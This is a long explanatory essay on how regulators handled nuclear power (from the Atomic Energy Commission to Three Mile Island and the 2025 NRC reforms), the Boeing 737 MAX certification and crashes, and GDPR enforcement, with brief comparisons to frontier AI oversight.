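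Congress would judge the members of the Atomic Energy Commission by how many reactors the industry built, so a delay to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit would also count against them. The commission's own experts had warned about the reactor's safety, but the commissioners, who wanted it built, could overrule the experts and keep their advice secret. The reactor partly melted down in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

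Congress responded in 1957 by giving the advisory committee a permanent legal role, making its reports public and requiring hearings on every reactor. The AEC opposed all three changes but accepted them because they were part of the Price-Anderson Act, which it badly wanted. The act added $500 million of government insurance to the $60 million that private insurers would offer for each reactor.

### The cooling tests and Calvert Cliffs

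By the late 1960s utilities were ordering reactors several times larger than those in operation. The AEC's licensing and inspection workload grew by about 600% between 1965 and 1970, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%. Experts had expected the containment building around a reactor, the last line of defence, to hold even if the core of a small reactor melted, but in 1967 an AEC task force acknowledged that it might fail around a large one. Safety now depended on emergency cooling systems, which flood the core with water if a pipe breaks.

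The AEC had little evidence that these emergency cooling systems worked, and it was diverting money from safety research to breeder reactors. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho heated a model core nine inches long, let the cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency water. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in size and design, so the tests did not prove that real systems would fail. But nobody had predicted the result, which cast doubt on the calculations behind the AEC's confidence.

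The AEC tried to keep the tests from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it published interim standards for emergency cooling, hoping to settle the matter before it could delay any licences. Critics attacked the standards as vague, and some scientists in the AEC's own laboratories shared their doubts. The agency then held 135 days of hearings, which filled more than 22,000 pages and led to small but important revisions. An agency responsible only for safety would have had much less reason to hide the tests, since it could have used them to make a good case for a bigger research budget.

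The second dispute was about the National Environmental Policy Act, a new law that required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC feared further delays, so it planned to rely on other agencies' assessments and to discuss the environment at a licence hearing only if somebody raised it. Environmentalists sued over two reactors at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. On 23 July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's interpretation "makes a mockery of the Act".

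The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, and his colleagues decided not to appeal. In October he told industry leaders to stop expecting the agency to fight their battles, because its job was to be a referee. But the 1954 law still required the agency to promote nuclear power, and only Congress could change that.

### The split, and what a builder had to prove

In 1956, congressional staff considered and rejected separate agencies for regulation and promotion, partly because they thought a purely regulatory body would struggle to recruit experts. The idea gained support as opposition to nuclear power grew, but the oil crisis of 1973–74 finally prompted the split. President Nixon wanted a new agency that could license reactors faster. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the AEC's two successors opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic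 Fission*, 2025). Research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department, and regulation went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

The NRC kept the AEC's system of two licences. To start building, a company had to describe the site, the design and the safety features, and give "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk to the public. NRC staff and the advisory committee reviewed the application, and a licensing board held a hearing. Before loading fuel into the finished plant, the company had to show that the plant met every safety requirement.

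This let companies start building before they had worked out all the details, which was useful for a new technology. But the full safety review came only at the second stage. By then the company had spent hundreds of millions of dollars and officials were reluctant to demand major changes, so Collingridge's dilemma arose within a single project.

The NRC can also order a running plant to shut down. This costs the owner far more than a typical fine, because the utility has to buy replacement electricity while the reactor is idle. On 13 March 1979 the NRC ordered five reactors to close because of errors in the calculations of whether their pipes would survive an earthquake. The order did not cover Three Mile Island, where the worst accident in the history of American nuclear power began 15 days later.

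### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a series of faults began in the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as it should but then failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The valve's indicator light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and about half the core melted.

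The containment held, and very little radiation escaped. President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate. Its report, *The Need For Change* (1979), found that any additional cancers would be too few to detect. It estimated that the accident would cost $1 billion to $1.86 billion if the reactor could be repaired, which proved impossible.

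A very similar event had occurred 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The same kind of valve had stuck open, and the operators had wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of its power and the operators stopped the leak after about 20 minutes, so it did no serious harm. Several people understood the danger:

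- A Babcock & Wilcox engineer urged the company, 13 months before Three Mile Island, to give operators clear instructions. It sent none.
- An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. The NRC did not warn the utilities.
- An NRC inspector raised the matter for about five months without success, then went directly to two of the commissioners. They took it seriously, but the meeting took place only a week before the accident.

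The NRC published a description of the Davis-Besse event, but it classified the event as a valve malfunction and left out what the operators had done. The regulator had the information it needed, and some of its staff had interpreted it correctly, but it had no system for turning such a report into an instruction to other plants. California's and New York's new incident reports for AI could fail in the same way if no one is assigned to look for patterns and warn other developers.

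The Kemeny Commission found that some of the AEC's promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety. It cited, among other evidence, the NRC's focus on licensing new plants and its reluctance to apply new standards to old ones. When a problem affected many plants, officials labelled it "generic" and could then license each plant without solving it. The industry had also delayed a requirement for better instruments that would have helped the operators at Three Mile Island.

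The NRC's checks were also narrow. Applicants had to analyse what would happen if one system failed, but not if two failed independently. The strictest rules covered only equipment classed as "safety-related". This class excluded the relief valve because a second valve behind it could stop a leak, and excluded the second valve because the relief valve was in front of it. Shortly before the accident, the NRC's principal inspector for the reactor completed an inspection by reading records and interviewing staff, without examining any equipment.

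Stricter compliance would not have been enough, because the plant's training programme already met the NRC's standards and its operators scored above the national average in the licensing exams. Kemeny and his colleagues thought there were so many rules that companies had come to confuse compliance with safety. In *Three Mile Island* (1980), Congress's auditors at the GAO reviewed eight investigations and found that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important.

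The NRC proposed to fine the plant's operator $155,000, the most the law allowed, according to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*. That was less than 0.02% of the lowest estimate of the accident's cost. In 1980 Congress raised the maximum fine for each violation from $5,000 to $100,000.

Changes to the rules mattered more. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980. It then required better training and control rooms, studied how small failures could grow into large ones, and opened an office to analyse incidents across all plants. It also expanded its programme of resident inspectors, who work at a plant full time, and put at least two at each site. These inspectors can watch the operators and notice things that no company would put in a report. No frontier AI law provides for similar inspectors.

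The Kemeny Commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. The government instead kept five commissioners and gave their chairman more power.

### How the industry learned to inspect itself

In 1979 the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its teams include experienced staff from other companies, who watch how people work and write up what needs improving. INPO gives each plant a grade from 1 to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the chief executives of all the utilities at an annual private meeting. The auditors promised in the White House's AI accord, by contrast, will report only to each company's own board.

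In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained that INPO worked better than most self-regulation mainly because, after Three Mile Island, executives realised that one badly run plant could turn the public against all the others and perhaps close them. This gave them a selfish reason to care how their colleagues ran their reactors, and a poor grade embarrassed them in front of people who understood what it meant. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) also attributes INPO's success to chief executives' involvement and harsh but private reviews.

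Insurance gave reactor owners a financial stake in each other's safety. Since 1975 the Price-Anderson Act has required all of them to contribute if an accident at any plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers. The utilities also insure their property through a mutual company that takes INPO's grades into account. INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but Devanney, an engineer who is otherwise very critical of American nuclear regulation, says a plant outside it would find insurance nearly impossible to get.

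Rees also showed that INPO needed the NRC's backing. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC, which unlike INPO had the power to close plants, shut Peach Bottom after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the utility's directors, blaming the company's leadership, and its two top executives soon left.

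American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by 2010. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980, but roughly one every three years by about 2010. Running time measures reliability as much as safety, but fewer sudden shutdowns mean fewer chances for a small fault to turn into an accident. Besides INPO, the NRC's new rules, longer experience and mergers that gave plants to specialist operators probably contributed to both improvements.

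Both systems still missed problems. In 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks in the reactor at Davis-Besse, the plant that had given the ignored warning in 1977. They prepared an order to close it for inspection by the end of the year, but let it run until February 2002 after the owner objected. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel, leaving less than one centimetre of lining to hold in the reactor's cooling water. The plant had been in the NRC's top performance category shortly before. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had influenced the delay. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, published by the campaign group POGO in 1999, had already accused the NRC of letting serious problems fester for years.

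The model also depends on conditions that other industries may not meet. In the 1980s most American utilities had a regional monopoly, so they lost no customers by teaching another utility how to run a safer plant. Competing companies have more to lose by sharing what they know.

### Did the rules make new plants unaffordable?

The main objection to strict nuclear regulation is that it stopped companies from building plants. The energy economist Charles Komanoff found in 1981 that the real cost of building a unit of nuclear capacity had risen by 142% between 1971 and 1978, compared with 68% for coal. He attributed most of the nuclear increase to new safety requirements. The physicist Bernard Cohen calculated that during the 1970s these requirements increased the steel in a typical plant by 41% and the piping by 50%. The worst costs came from rules that changed during construction, because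 workers had to tear out finished work while interest on the loans kept growing.

Cohen and others argued that this had made people less safe, because utilities burned coal instead, and air pollution from coal has killed far more people than American nuclear power has. This is a strong argument, much like Peltzman's about medicines that never reached the market.

But the cost figures do not show that regulation was the only cause. The increase Komanoff measured was over before Three Mile Island, so the rules adopted after the accident cannot explain it. Utilities had placed their last reactor orders for decades by 1978, after electricity demand had grown more slowly than they expected and interest rates had risen. A 2020 study in *Joule* by Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, caused more than half the rise in costs from 1976 to 1987. Some of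 the extra supervision was there to document compliance, so regulation accounts for part of those expenses too. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase.

Researchers also disagree about international comparisons. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus reported in 2016 that construction costs in South Korea had fallen over time, which suggests that safe plants need not keep getting more expensive. Critics, including Jonathan Koomey, objected that the study left out interest and relied on South Korean figures that outsiders could not check.

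The most recent American example is Plant Vogtle in Georgia. In 2008 its owners applied to build two reactors under a newer system that combines the construction and operating licences, and they received approval in 2012. The first reactor did not enter service until 2023, and the project cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. The builders had started with an incomplete design, and the main contractor went bankrupt. An 18-month review would have saved a little over two of the fifteen years between the application and the first reactor entering service. Regulation has probably made American reactors considerably more expensive, but faster approval would not by itself make them affordable.

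### Trump's deadlines

Politicians of both parties wanted the NRC to work faster. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which told the agency to rewrite its mission statement so that its regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. President Trump went much further on 23 May 2025 with *Executive Order 14300* (White House, 2025). He noted that the country had authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but that only two of those authorised since had come into service, and he blamed the NRC's aversion to risk.

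The NRC must now decide on any new reactor within 18 months and on extending an existing plant's licence within a year (State of Oklahoma, *Executive Order 14300*). The agency charges applicants by the hour, and Trump ordered it to cap these fees to enforce the deadlines (White House, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*), so if a review runs over, the NRC has to finish it without charging for the extra work. This penalty is milder than the one in the 1938 drug law, which let a medicine go on sale if the FDA missed its deadline, but it still gives managers a reason to stop asking applicants questions.

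The order also affects the NRC's purpose and independence. The agency must now balance safety against the benefits of nuclear power for the economy and national security, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). Congress had created the NRC so that promoting those benefits would be another agency's job. Trump also ordered staff cuts at the NRC, which Axios' *Trump nuclear orders aim to greatly speed reactor construction* (2025) described as already understaffed. In June 2025 he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause.

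The NRC has moved quickly since. In December 2025 it finished its safety review of a new type of reactor in Wyoming. The review took about 18 months, nine months less than first planned. In July 2026 the agency proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). A September proposal would also change the rules for existing plants (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). Trump had given the agency until 23 November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules.

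The first major reactor rule became final in October. It lets companies support an application with test results from reactors that the Energy Department or the Department of War has authorised (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain how their plant differs from the test reactor. Using these results is sensible, but many of them will come from a department whose job is to promote nuclear power, so the NRC will need enough staff to check them independently.

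In November the NRC narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the body whose warning the AEC had overruled in 1956. The committee will concentrate on new designs and important safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). It will no longer have to review licence renewals, a change that could affect 85 of them (Gayed, 2026, *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*). The committee's chairman supports the change, and reviewing familiar reactors may well be a poor use of part-time experts' time. But ageing plants can develop new problems, as Davis-Besse showed, and the Kemeny Commission had wanted to strengthen the committee.

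None of this has yet caused an accident, and some of the old procedures were surely wasteful. But a president has been able to weaken the separation between regulator and promoter without repealing the law that created it. INPO still inspects the plants, but if Rees was right about Peach Bottom, it will have less influence over stubborn companies once they stop believing that the NRC would shut them down.

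## The Boeing 737 MAX: safety checks delegated to the manufacturer

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do most of the checks on new designs on its behalf, whereas the nuclear regulator posts its own inspectors at power plants. Under this arrangement, the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software could repeatedly push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Some of the Boeing employees checking the design for the FAA had seen warning signs but had not passed them on.

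### How an airliner gets approved

An airliner, like a medicine, needs approval before anyone can sell it for use. To get a type certificate for the design, the manufacturer must show through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that it meets the FAA's standards. The FAA must decide whether it does. The factory needs a separate certificate, and so does each finished aeroplane.

A company that modifies an existing model can apply for an amended certificate, and the FAA then concentrates on what has changed. The MAX was the thirteenth model in a family that dated from 1967. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General (2020), the Transportation Department's internal watchdog, Boeing applied in January 2012 and got its certificate in March 2017. Amending an old certificate saves a lot of work, but it encourages engineers to look at each new part in isolation. All Boeing's other airliners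 had a modern system for helping pilots prioritise warnings, but Boeing persuaded the FAA that giving the MAX one would be impractical and too expensive.

### How Boeing's employees came to act for the FAA

Federal law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private individuals, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. A manufacturer's engineers know their aircraft better than any official could, and aircraft have become much more complex. Without delegation, either the government would have to hire many more specialists or manufacturers would wait much longer for approval.

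The FAA used to appoint these people individually. In 2005 it created a programme, fully in place in 2009, under which it delegates work to a company and a unit of the company's employees acts for the FAA. An early review by the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the programme had greatly reduced the FAA's role in choosing these employees. Boeing had about 1,500 of them. The FAA office that oversaw them had 42 to 45 staff, including about two dozen engineers, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the report of an 18-month investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

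The FAA was supposed to delegate routine work and handle anything new or critical to safety itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. Delegating this much was not unusual; in 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

Boeing still paid and supervised the people who represented the FAA. In a company survey in November 2016, 39% of respondents said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing also stood to lose money if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train for the MAX in a simulator. In that case, it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had an option on 191 more,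 so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million with this one customer.

### Software that grew more powerful

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counteract this. MCAS could bring the nose down without any command from the pilot by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure how steeply the wings meet the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight, and could do so again after the pilot corrected it.

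The original version of MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if something failed. The chief project engineer, who approved the change, later told the committee's staff he had not known that MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

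| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result "catastrophic" | Investigators found no sign that Boeing told it |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an older system, to avoid extra certification work and training | Investigators found no sign that the delegate who agreed to this told it |
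| March 2016 | Managers approved the more powerful MCAS | Officials who agreed the same day to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual were unaware of the change |
| June 2016 | A delegate raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, which colleagues dismissed | The delegate did not tell it |
| August 2017 | Boeing found that an alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft, and planned to fix it in 2020 | It learned of this after the first crash |

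FAA guidance assumes that pilots will react to such a malfunction within four seconds, so the result of the 2012 test should have worried anyone who saw it. At least four delegates knew the result. But no rule required Boeing to share it, and several of the other omissions did not break any rules either.

AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports the inspector general's finding that Boeing had not submitted certification documents showing how much more strongly the revised MCAS could push the nose down. But Courthouse News reported that FAA staff involved in flight testing had heard about the changes, while the agency's certification engineers had not. Poor communication inside the FAA therefore made Boeing's omission more dangerous.

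Pilots knew the least about MCAS. Those who had flown the previous 737 needed only computer-based training, which the FAA thought would take about two hours, and their manual did not explain the system.

### Two crashes in five months

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, realised that the crew could use two switches to cut the power to the stabiliser. They did so and landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

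The next morning a different crew took off in the same aeroplane. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and after 13 minutes the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

In early November, Boeing and the FAA sent pilots instructions for dealing with such a malfunction, but neither named MCAS. The FAA had mentioned it in a draft but deleted the reference. Boeing described the software to airlines on 10 November, after some of them asked about it.

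In December FAA staff estimated that if Boeing never corrected MCAS, the MAX would have more than 15 fatal crashes during the life of the fleet, or about one every two years for 30 years, and that over 2,900 people would die. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, expected by July 2019. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later defended the decision by saying that pilots are part of the system and that the FAA relies on them to do certain things. He also said he had not known the details of the estimate.

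The decision was less reckless than the prediction of 15 crashes suggests, because the estimate assumed a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft and only a few hundred were flying. If the risk was proportional to the number of aircraft in service, the chance of another crash before July was a few per cent. That would still be a very high risk for a modern airliner, and it assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly, which Boeing's own test pilot had failed to do. If one pilot in ten failed, the risk would be ten times higher.

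On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off from Addis Ababa. A sensor failed, MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed after six minutes, killing all 157 people on board. Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft since the first crash.

### China first, America last

China grounded the MAX on 11 March, the day after the second crash, and Indonesia did the same within hours. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March. That evening the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the agency's review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft". Canada grounded the MAX the next morning. Boeing then showed FAA officials how closely the flight paths of the two crashed planes matched, along with physical evidence from the wreckage, and the United States grounded the MAX that afternoon.

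The FAA took pride in basing its decisions on data, and on 11 March it had little data from Ethiopia. Other regulators thought two similar crashes of a new model were enough to stop flights until somebody could explain them. They were in effect asking for evidence that the MAX was safe. Boeing had to provide such evidence before certification, but once the aircraft was in service, the FAA expected those who wanted to ground it to show that it was unsafe.

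China was right to ground the MAX, though it may have had mixed motives, since it was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a competing airliner. The case also shows the value of several regulators that can each stop the same product. The FAA let the MAX fly again after 20 months, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

### Was delegation to blame?

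In findings published in September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing for bad technical assumptions and for concealing information. It also blamed the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight", which it attributed to regulatory capture. It described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, including one about lightning protection on the 787, another Boeing airliner. In a draft survey of the FAA's certification staff, 56% thought that outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

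The committee's senior Republicans took a milder view of the evidence, saying that the FAA had followed its certification process and that the problem lay in assumptions the agency and Boeing now had to reconsider, according to AJOT. The inspector general also concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed established processes, but that weaknesses in those processes left the FAA with a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, AVweb reported. An FAA review drafted between the crashes had also found no violations.

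Despite their political differences, both sides accepted that Boeing could largely comply with the process and still produce a dangerous aircraft. This reflects worse on the system than a simple violation would have, because enforcing the same rules more strictly would not have helped much.

Defenders of delegation cite the safety record of American airlines, which had one passenger death in roughly 90 million flights between 2010 and 2018. Elwell repeated these figures two months after the second crash. This record makes it hard to argue that delegation is always unsafe, but it leaves out both MAX crashes, which happened to foreign airlines. It also reflects better pilot training, air traffic control and warning equipment, and many of the aircraft flying in those years had been certified before the FAA expanded delegation in 2009. The committee identified the 787 and the MAX as two models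 developed under the newer programme, and the FAA grounded both, the 787 because of battery fires. Two models are a small sample, and the committee did not blame delegation for all their faults.

The argument from expertise is stronger. A Boeing delegate asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS malfunction, and in June 2016 a delegate raised the problem again. They understood the aircraft well enough to see the danger, but they took their concerns to colleagues who wanted to finish the aircraft on time. An international panel of regulators found that Boeing's internal procedures made it hard for delegates to talk freely to the FAA. The FAA probably needs manufacturers' engineers, but it has to choose them, protect them and hear from them directly.

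Frontier AI developers have even more freedom than Boeing had, because the employees who test their models have no duty to represent a regulator. Outside auditors, like those promised in the White House accord, may help, but experiments suggest that auditors are more honest when the companies they check don't choose or pay them.

### The 2020 law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, with support from both parties. Several of its provisions respond directly to what went wrong with MCAS:

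- manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical features, including systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command
- the FAA must approve each new delegate, and companies may not stop delegates from talking to it
- the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical feature
- supervisors who interfere with delegates' work can face fines, and manufacturers' employees have whistleblower protection

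The law kept delegation, so it works only if the FAA has enough capable people to supervise the delegates. In February 2021 the inspector general found that the agency still did not oversee Boeing's delegates thoroughly and was short of engineers, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). Three years later, an expert panel set up under the law reported that Boeing had made it harder to interfere with delegates by reorganising the delegates' unit, but that managers could still retaliate against them through decisions about pay and layoffs.

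Congress also required any new airliner the FAA approved after December 2022 to have a modern warning system. When two more versions of the MAX were about to miss this deadline, Congress exempted them on condition that the whole MAX fleet get other improvements, including an extra source of angle-of-attack data. The FAA approved the larger of the two, the MAX 10, in October 2026 after extensive safety reviews, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026). Ryan's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026) reports that this approval triggered the requirement to upgrade the rest of the fleet.

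### Fines, a criminal case and a limit on production

Fines had done little to change Boeing before the crashes. In December 2015 it agreed to pay $12 million and improve its internal controls to settle 13 FAA investigations, some over problems it had known about and not corrected. It faced up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. Its gross profits from 2010 to 2015 exceeded $80 billion. In 2021 the FAA collected another $5.4 million because Boeing had not met the agreement's terms.

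The Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA by misleading the officials who decided what training pilots needed. In January 2021 the department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms of their agreement. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Most of this was compensation for airlines, $500 million was for the victims' families, and $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. Prosecutors based the penalty on what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. A penalty equal to the savings removes the profit from an offence only if the company is certain to be caught. In 2022 a jury acquitted the only individual charged, a former chief technical pilot.

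On 5 January 2024, two days before the three years ended, a panel covering an unused door blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts for a repair, and nobody had put them back. This time the FAA grounded the affected aircraft within a day.

The Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. A judge rejected the plea deal in December 2024. Under the new administration, prosecutors negotiated another agreement that required no guilty plea and no independent monitor. It was worth $1.1 billion, including money that Boeing would spend on its own safety programmes. In November 2025, almost five years after the prosecution began, the same judge dismissed the case at the government's request, ending it without a conviction. He wrote that the agreement did not secure enough accountability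 to protect passengers, but that he had no legal power to block it.

The FAA's response to the door panel failure was quicker and probably more effective. In January 2024 it barred Boeing from building more than 38 MAX aircraft a month until the FAA was satisfied with the quality of the work. Airlines pay most of the price of an aircraft on delivery, so every month under the limit could cost Boeing far more than the FAA's usual fines. The limit mattered less at first, because strikes and quality problems kept production below 38 for much of 2024. But Boeing could not exceed the limit without convincing the FAA of its quality, which put the burden of proof back on the company. The nearest equivalent in frontier AI law is the EU's power to restrict an AI model.

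The FAA raised the limit to 42 aircraft a month in October 2025. Boeing has since been testing a rate of 47 and is cautious about going to 52, according to CAPA's *Boeing testing production rate of 47 aircraft per month*. The FAA has also let Boeing's delegates issue final certificates for some new aeroplanes again, which is part of the work the agency took over after the crashes. In November 2026 Boeing still had to pass an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new assembly line and speed up production (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

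## Data protection: large fines and slow cases

Boeing could easily afford the FAA's fines. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which controls how organisations use information about people, allows much larger ones, up to 4% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. Since the law took effect on 25 May 2018, regulators have fined technology companies billions of euros. But the biggest cases took years, and most of the money remains unpaid. One of the fastest changes came from an emergency order that involved no fine.

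### One country leads each case

Every EU country has its own data protection regulator. So that a company doesn't have to answer to all of them, the GDPR gives the lead to the regulator in the country where the company has its main European seat. The others can object to the lead regulator's draft decision. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, settles the dispute.

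Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple have their European headquarters in Ireland, partly for tax reasons, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) therefore leads many of the most important cases for about 450 million Europeans. Its 2024 budget was about €28 million, and Meta's revenue exceeded that in less than two hours. In 2025 the DPC received 16,160 new cases, 45% more than the year before, and concluded 11,734, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). Other regulators are stretched too. Portugal's opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines, totalling €47,000.

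### Four and a half years for one complaint

On the day the GDPR took effect, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint against Facebook on behalf of a user. Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta, had relied on users' consent to show them advertising based on their behaviour. Shortly before the law applied, it told users to accept new terms of service or lose access. It then argued that these terms were a contract to provide a service that included personalised advertising, so it no longer needed consent for most of its uses of their data. noyb replied that Facebook was forcing people to consent. A Belgian user made the same complaint about Instagram, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*.

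The table combines the dates given there with the chronology in the Data Protection Commission's *Schedule to Draft Decision of the IE SA* (2021).

| Stage of the Facebook case | Finished | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Austria's regulator passes on the complaint and the DPC opens an inquiry | 20 August 2018 | 3 months |
| An investigator hears both sides and writes a report | 15 April 2020 | 20 months |
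| The DPC's decision-maker writes a preliminary draft | 14 May 2021 | 13 months |
| Both sides comment and the DPC completes its draft decision | 6 October 2021 | 5 months |
| Other regulators object and the European board rules | 5 December 2022 | 14 months |
| The DPC issues the final decision | 31 December 2022 | 1 month |

Facebook caused little of this delay. It got one short extension and commented on each draft within five weeks, while noyb took more than nine weeks to comment on one of them. The 13 months between the investigator's report and the preliminary draft are the hardest to justify, because the chronology lists almost nothing for that period.

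The 14 months of argument between regulators were more useful. In its draft decision, the DPC accepted Facebook's contract argument and proposed a fine of only €28–36 million for Facebook's failure to explain its practices clearly, according to Hunton's *Irish DPC draft decision permits Facebook to rely on contractual necessity*. Ten of the 47 regulators objected to parts of the drafts. The board rejected many of their objections but agreed that Meta could not use a contract to justify this kind of advertising. The final fines were €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram. Without the dispute, Meta would have had a decision sooner but could have kept using the contract to justify its advertising.

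The DPC also gave Meta three months to comply. Meta switched to another legal argument in April 2023. It began asking Europeans for consent only that November, more than five years after the complaint, with a paid version as the alternative. By then it had lost a separate case at the EU's Court of Justice, and Norway's regulator had used an emergency power to ban the practice there.

Cases still take years. In November 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced an €11 million fine over the dating app Tinder, nearly seven years after opening its inquiry in January 2020.

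### Over €4 billion in fines, €20 million collected

By April 2026 the DPC had imposed about €4.04 billion in fines and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Fines*. Most of the money collected came from one €17 million fine on Facebook. The ten fines larger than that were all still under appeal, including one WhatsApp received in August 2021. Meta's companies account for about 70% of the total imposed. Meta's largest fine, €1.2 billion in 2023, was also the largest overall. It was about 1% of the company's revenue in the previous year, well below the legal maximum.

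Ireland has imposed more than half of the roughly €7 billion in fines from all European regulators. RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines* reports that Ireland's total is almost four times that of France, which comes second, and that Ireland has issued eight of the ten largest fines. However, regulators imposed fines in only 1.3% of cases between 2018 and 2023.

The gap between fines and payments comes mainly from Irish law, which doesn't let the DPC collect a fine until a court confirms it. Judges may yet uphold these fines, but a company that can keep €1.2 billion for several more years has a good reason to appeal even if it expects to lose. Ireland could reduce this incentive by requiring a deposit or a bank guarantee from companies that appeal.

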